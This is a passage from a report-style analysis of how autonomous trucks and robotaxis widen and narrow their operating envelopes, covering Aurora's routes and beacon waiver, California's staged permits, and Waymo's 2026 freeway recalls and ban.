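Its next route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, opened in October and brought a new hazard, dust storms. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explains that the company had to validate the trucks in these storms, where their combined sensors see twice as far as cameras. It had also validated more types of trailer. Still only five trucks were in operation, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

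The steps got larger early in 2026, when a single software release added rain, fog and heavy wind, the return trip from El Paso to Fort Worth, and both directions between El Paso and Phoenix. Aurora wanted this partly because bad weather had restricted its driverless work in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, more than 1,000 miles, is also longer than one human driver may legally cover without a break.

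By January the trucks had driven more than 250,000 miles without a collision that Aurora attributed to its system. That is a good record for the conditions in which they drove, but nearly all those miles came before the release that allowed them to drive in rain.

Longer routes also make recovery harder, even if the driving is identical. Dallas and Houston are roughly 240 miles apart, so with a crew at each end, one can reach any stopped truck in about two hours at 60 mph. On a 1,000-mile route with the same arrangement, a truck that stops halfway waits more than eight hours. A gate for the Phoenix route therefore needs a recovery drill in the desert as well as evidence about driving.

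#### New trucks and a larger fleet

Aurora had ten trucks running driverless in December 2025. It then cut that number to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for its second-generation hardware. It put this hardware on a new fleet based on a different manufacturer's truck, which was also meant to end the need for an observer. Aurora (2025) required a completed safety case for the new trucks before they could run without an observer.

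The new trucks launched in July 2026, when Aurora's network had ten driverless routes (Aurora, 2026). The investor guide *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) reports that more than 20 were built or in the fleet by early December, and that the company planned to add 20 a week. At that rate Aurora would end the year with about 100, half the 200 it had promised. Aurora's target for 2030 is 30,000, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026).

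### Who sets out the warning triangles?

When a heavy truck stops on or beside a US highway for any reason other than normal traffic, the driver has ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On an ordinary stretch of road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck and the other two go about 100 feet behind and ahead of it. A truck with nobody aboard can reach its safe state on the shoulder but have no way to set out the devices.

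Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, refused. FMCSA (2024) notes that the companies wanted permission for "any configuration of similar effectiveness", and wanted it to cover similar companies too. According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, the agency also pointed out that the lights sit at the front, so a driver coming from behind might see the back of the truck before the lights.

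Aurora sued, then dropped the case after it received a temporary waiver in October 2025. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) ran for three months, after which the agency would reissue it unless Aurora had broken the terms or a safety deficiency had come to light. This is a written condition for going back, but it doesn't specify how serious the deficiency must be.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarises what Aurora reported from that period. Thirty-four trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora knew of no malfunctions, and nobody hit a truck while its beacons were flashing.

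Ten hours is enough to reveal a badly made lamp but not to show that beacons prevent crashes. If 1,200 vehicles an hour pass a stopped truck and each has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, as in the earlier example of a car on the shoulder, ten hours would produce 0.012 crashes on average. Even if beacons made a crash 50 times as likely, ten hours would still pass without one more often than not. Evidence that beacons work therefore has to come mainly from two 2022 studies. Waymo sponsored one, and Aurora prepared the other itself.

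#### The exemption and the truckers' objections

FMCSA granted a five-year exemption on 7 October 2026. Any company with Level 4 trucks can use it by giving notice and meeting the conditions. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, lists the main conditions. The beacons must be visible from the front and rear and come on within five minutes, with the hazard lights still flashing. Companies have five days to report a crash involving a stop that required beacons, and must report on their operations every year.

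The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), a truckers' group, objects that the beacons may not work on a truck that has lost power or is lying on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles also fall over and that drivers sometimes misplace them, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). The agency said it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often, but ten hours of use could hardly have produced such data.

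OOIDA's point about power is stronger because it describes a common-cause failure. The electrical fault that stops a truck could also put out its beacons and hazard lights, whereas a warning triangle needs no electricity. Testers can check this by cutting the truck's main power and timing how long the beacons last. On the Phoenix route, they might have to last more than eight hours.

Hills and bends are another difficulty, because a beacon on a truck hidden by a crest gives no warning until the truck itself comes into view. Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the normal rule calls for a triangle 100 to 500 feet from the truck, towards whatever blocks the view, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). A car at 70 mph needs about 145 metres to stop if its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², so a triangle 500 feet (152 metres)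 back gives just enough room.

On a straight, flat road, the beacon is the better option. A triangle 100 feet back adds only about one second of warning at 70 mph, and the beacon spares a person a walk beside fast traffic. A sensible compromise would be for driverless trucks to avoid stopping just beyond crests and bends when they can still choose where to stop. Their maps already contain the information needed to do this.

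A cargo-van driver challenged the earlier waivers, and on 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend them while it considered the case. The driver asked the court to reconsider, citing internal material that a current Aurora employee had allegedly supplied.

### Permits in stages

Some governments write stages into law. In California, a company must test with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can deploy commercially. Revised rules the state adopted in April 2026 opened this path to heavy trucks for the first time.

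| | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Total before deployment | 100,000 miles | 1,000,000 miles |

Automotive Fleet gives the mileage for each phase and says the company must also prepare a structured safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the totals and notes that trucks must drive at least 200,000 of their million miles in California. So Aurora's 250,000 driverless miles in other states could not have met the requirement on their own.

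The mileage is a minimum amount of experience, like the 25 or 40 hours of test flying that Kitplanes mentions for home-built aircraft, and it is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's comparison uses a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with five times that rate would still have about a 40 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

Where a company drives those miles matters more. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires an applicant with light vehicles to certify that it tested them throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD), so a company that wants to carry passengers in fog must have tested in fog. Certain later changes require a permit modification, which gives the state another chance to approve or refuse.

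The California DMV can also narrow a company's operating envelope. It may limit fleet size, location, speed or weather when public safety requires it, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for revoking a permit. This lets the regulator act on dangers nobody foresaw, but leaves companies unsure what would make them lose their permit.

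China's permits control growth more directly, since the freeze after the Wuhan stoppage also kept companies from adding cars to existing services.

### Commercial pressure

Staging costs money, because a company pays for the whole operation while only part of it earns revenue. Aurora had $3 million of revenue in 2025 and used $581 million of cash in its operations. A manager in that position has a strong reason to treat a launch date as the condition for moving to the next stage, and to look for evidence that supports that date.

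The public record doesn't show that Aurora skipped a stage, and some of it suggests the company didn't. Aurora had aimed to run trucks without an observer in the second quarter of 2026, but the new fleet launched only in July. Parts shortages and quality checks on components then slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). A company that ignored its gates would have had fewer delays. But outsiders can't see the safety case, so they can't tell whether a failed test or a late delivery caused a delay.

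Kodiak, a competitor, delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with an observer aboard before it announced driverless runs. A long supervised period like this is expensive, and it doesn't guarantee that the decision to remove the observers is sound. That depends on whether the observers' interventions and the faults tested on those trips shaped the decision.

One safeguard is to have someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch decide whether to widen the envelope. Another is to announce the conditions for starting a stage instead of its date, though investors may not like this.

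### Several changes at once

Suppose a release adds three kinds of weather and three new stretches of road, and hard braking then rises by a third. Engineers can separate wet miles from dry ones in the logs, but there may be too few foggy miles on any one road to show whether fog, the road or the combination caused the increase.

Aurora has a reasonable defence. It argues that US interstate highways resemble one another, so skills learned on one carry over to the next. It also first runs new routes with supervision, as it did between Dallas and Laredo in February 2026. A company can also test changes separately before combining them in one release.

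The argument is less convincing for the second-generation trucks, where new hardware and a new vehicle coincided with a plan to remove the observer. PACCAR had asked for the observer because of parts in its own truck, so a different truck might not need one. Even so, running the new trucks with an observer for a few months first would have made the cause of any surprise easier to trace.

Changing one condition at a time can be too slow. Eight conditions at six weeks each would take about 11 months. A workable compromise is to change several conditions together while a supervisor is aboard, then remove the supervisor for one condition at a time.

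### Fleet size as part of the envelope

A risk too small to notice in a pilot can matter in a large fleet, even if every vehicle drives the same way. Companies often miss this and treat adding vehicles as only a manufacturing decision. Aurora's 34 trucks used their beacons for ten hours in three months. At the same rate, 30,000 trucks would use them for about 35,000 hours a year. With the same illustrative one-in-a-million risk, roughly 42 vehicles would crash into stopped trucks every year. If beacons were a quarter worse than triangles, about eight of those crashes would be due to the difference, and no trial with 34 trucks could have detected that difference.

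As the fleet grows, FMCSA's annual reports could show such a difference, provided the agency compares crashes per hour of beacon use with crashes per hour of triangle use.

An operator can grow in stages by doubling the fleet, then holding its size steady while gathering evidence. Going from 20 trucks to 30,000 takes between ten and eleven doublings. At 20 new trucks a week, the first doubling would take one week. If the doublings were spread evenly until the end of 2030, each would last about four and a half months, long enough to run a fleet drill, hire staff and see some bad weather.

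## Narrowing the envelope after failures

Holding a fleet's size steady between doublings gives problems time to appear. When one does, the operator may have to close part of the envelope it has already opened, such as night work or a type of road. This goes more smoothly if the operator has already settled what triggers a restriction, who may order it, how fast it takes effect and what evidence ends it. For the delivery robots, the plan might look like this:

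| Trigger | Restriction | Who orders it | Time allowed | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot enters a closed street | No robot uses that street | Any remote agent | 2 minutes | Someone confirms that the street is open |
| A second robot does so elsewhere within a month | No work near any roadworks | The duty manager | 1 hour | A fix passes tests on many kinds of closure |
| Eight degraded events at night in a month | Daytime work only | Nobody; the rule is automatic | The same evening | A revised safety case for night work |
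| A robot injures someone and the cause is unclear | The whole fleet parks | The duty manager or a regulator | 10 minutes | The head of safety accepts the investigation's findings |

Almost anyone on duty can narrow the envelope in this plan, but few people can widen it again, because a missing restriction can lead to someone's death, while a needless one prevents some deliveries.

Operators need to narrow the envelope quickly after a failure, because machines with the same software tend to repeat one another's mistakes. If a robotaxi reaches a closed lane every five minutes, and staff take half an hour to notice that the first one drove in, six more will have arrived by then. Operators also have to plan for machines that are outside the new envelope when it takes effect. If the new envelope excludes motorways, a robotaxi already on one should leave at the next exit, because stopping at once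 would create a new hazard.

### California's powers

An operator can usually act first because it sees its own data, but it loses revenue when it restricts itself. A regulator can step in when the operator is too slow. California's DMV can limit a fleet's size or ODD, and its 2026 rules also let it shorten operating hours or require a person in each car, without suspending the whole permit.

The department normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard" or if the cars are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. To end it, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the problem. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules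 set no numerical standard for that decision.

### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025. At a press event before the launch, its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, noted that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can also differ there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction and police activity caused trouble over the following year.

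| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Driverless freeway rides begin in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee begins the review that leads to the first freeway restrictions |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
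| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway operations begin to resume |
| 29 June | The last driverless-capable car has the update |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return, first in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
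| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides in all its markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The dates from April to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. Nine days passed between the first incident in Phoenix and the start of the committee's review, and five of the six incidents happened on the day before the review began. Closing every freeway after one incident in five months would have been drastic, since that incident could have looked like a fluke. But the closures were planned, so a list of them already existed. Keeping cars off the affected ramps after 11 April would have been a small restriction and might have prevented the other five incidents.

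Waymo reacted faster in May, restricting freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month in which the car sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, then left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo's cars had missed signs at ramps in Phoenix, but in the Bay Area they drove between the cones because the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo had ended its first restriction after improving how its cars handled known closures. That was a reasonable response to the Phoenix incidents, but it did not prevent those in the Bay Area.

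Waymo also kept expanding its freeway service between restrictions, adding Miami in May and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Miami launch came within a month of the last incidents in Phoenix. A contraction plan could prevent this by freezing any expansion that involves the same hazard until the fix has its own track record.

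#### When service resumed

Press accounts date the return to freeways a month later than the recall report does. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) describes public rides returning on 29 July, when passengers had to join an interest list. Waymo may have run the cars without paying passengers in between, which would have been a sensible intermediate stage, but it has not described what it did in those weeks.

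SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) calls the episode a six-week recall, which matches the time from the first recall filing to the public return. But passengers were without freeway rides for about ten weeks.

Waymo also resumed freeway operations four days before every car had the new software, though it may have sent only updated cars onto freeways during that time.

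### What the first remedy fixed

When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only as better software and additional operating procedures. In its amended filing of 2 July, Waymo said the new software recognised freeway work zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

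These changes are good because they cover both kinds of failure and limit the harm if a car gets in anyway. But neither version of the filing includes test results, so the public could learn what Waymo had changed but not how many closures the new software had encountered or how often it had failed.

The later record is discouraging. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), summarising a November recall filing, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If there were no others after the public return, that is eleven in 15 weeks, or about three every four weeks, compared with about two every four weeks in the June recall, which lists 13 incidents in the 27 weeks from the launch to 18 May.

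The record shows that the remedy had not solved the problem, but these counts do not show that the software got worse. The fleet had grown, Austin had joined the freeway service, and Waymo mentioned "other events" in the spring that it did not list. The number of incursions per closure may well have fallen. The cars may also have entered more slowly, as the remedy intended, but Waymo has not published their speeds.

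In the Interstate 280 incident, by contrast, a Waymo car tried to get past a patrol car that was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no road sign or marking explains this, but most drivers understand that they should stay behind. The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may never have applied here.

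One of the two November recalls concerns another misunderstanding with police. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. While a software fix can take months, a company can bar its cars from a type of road within hours.

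### The "imminent hazard" finding

California DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars were an imminent hazard because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Calling them an imminent hazard legally allowed the department to skip the 30 days' notice. At the rate of October and early November, Waymo's cars would have entered about eight more closed lanes in those 30 days.

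Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, and continued testing with specialists at the wheel. Waymo told Engadget that it had done this to evaluate its performance (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

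The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the incursions were safe. Eleven incursions without a collision are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision rate as high as 24 percent. This bound assumes the incursions were independent, which is doubtful when three cars enter the same closure. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and the people in a closed lane are often on foot.

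"Isolated" is easier to defend if it describes how rarely the cars fail. In May, Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Seven incursions in a day are less than 0.1 percent of that. But the 10,000 figure isn't limited to freeways, and the relevant failure rate is the one at freeway closures, which may be far higher.

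Waymo deserves credit for the wider pause, since no regulator had ordered it outside California. But keeping its cars on freeways elsewhere would have been hard to defend unless it could show that the fault was specific to California, and the earlier incidents in Phoenix suggested that it wasn't.

Under the ban, some trips will take much longer on city streets, and a passenger who finds the robotaxi too slow may choose a human-driven car on the freeway. That could increase total crashes, since Waymo's overall safety record is good, although that record doesn't cover freeways. This is a reason to have a quick, well-defined way to end the ban, but not to leave road workers exposed in the meantime.

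### Flooded roads

Waymo's response to flooding was faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the envelope of all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo decided on a recall four days later.

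The restriction did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater altogether. A month later, several encountered flash floods in Atlanta, and one needed recovery, according to Fox Business. Waymo then paused service there. It also paused service in Texas that month because cars were entering flooded streets.

A restriction that depends on predicting floods fails when the prediction is wrong. The April restriction also covered only faster roads, so it may not have applied to every street where cars encountered water in May. Pausing operations across a whole city is crude, but it requires only a forecast of heavy rain, not a forecast for each street.

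A pause for bad weather can end once the water drains, but the underlying defect remains, so the April restriction has to stay until the cars reliably stop for deep water. Waymo was still developing that remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA (2026) required it to add a description of the remedy to the filing.

### Halving Cruise's fleet

In August 2023, an emergency vehicle on its way to a call hit a Cruise robotaxi that had entered a San Francisco junction on a green light, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The next day, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Mission Local (2023) reported that the department reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits.

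Halving the number of cars halves the expected harm, but each remaining car is as likely as before to misjudge a fire engine. In early October, about six weeks after the request, a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. Running fewer cars had made such a crash less likely on any given day, but it had not fixed the flaw in the cars still on the road.

Cutting the fleet works better against problems that grow faster than the fleet, such as the backlog of requests for remote help in the blackout example. It is also a reasonable stopgap when nobody yet knows the cause. Once investigators know that the problem involves emergency vehicles, keeping cars away from active emergencies should reduce the risk more than a fleet cut would, while disrupting service less.

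### Evidence for reopening

The California DMV wants evidence that Waymo's driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to CBS News. A description of new software should not be enough, because Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June remedy. An update from late 2025 may also have failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Federal regulators are investigating, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, The Straits Times reports.

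The calculation that determines how much evidence is needed to widen an envelope can also set a standard for reopening it. Suppose the fleet meets freeway closures 200 times a week, or 10,400 times a year, and the regulator will accept one incursion a year. Showing a failure rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes about 31,000 varied trials without a failure. Supervised driving would take three years to meet that many closures at the same pace.

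Better information about closures makes the task much smaller. If nine closures in ten are planned, and routing keeps the cars away from 99 percent of those, the software has to recognise only about 1,130 closures a year by itself. About 3,400 trials without a failure would then be enough, and engineers could run many of them in simulation. They would also have to check the 99 percent figure, for example by comparing the company's closure data with what supervised cars find on the road.

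The trials should include closures that the engineers did not use to develop the fix. Software that now handles the cones near Burlingame may still fail when a crew marks a lane with barrels, or when a moving truck with a flashing arrow closes it. Traffic breaks need separate trials because they use no cones.

The requirements for returning to the wider envelope should also get stricter after each failure, just as a backup controller should keep control after repeated handovers. Waymo's freeway service was restricted three times between April and November.

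*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall over closed lanes covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. Once it has a remedy, Waymo could reopen freeways in stages, much as Apollo Go restarted in Wuhan's outer districts. It could start with daytime driving on a few stretches with no planned roadwork, with specialists aboard at first. Under a written rule, it could then close a stretch to the whole fleet within minutes of any incursion into a closed lane, and close all freeways again after a second.
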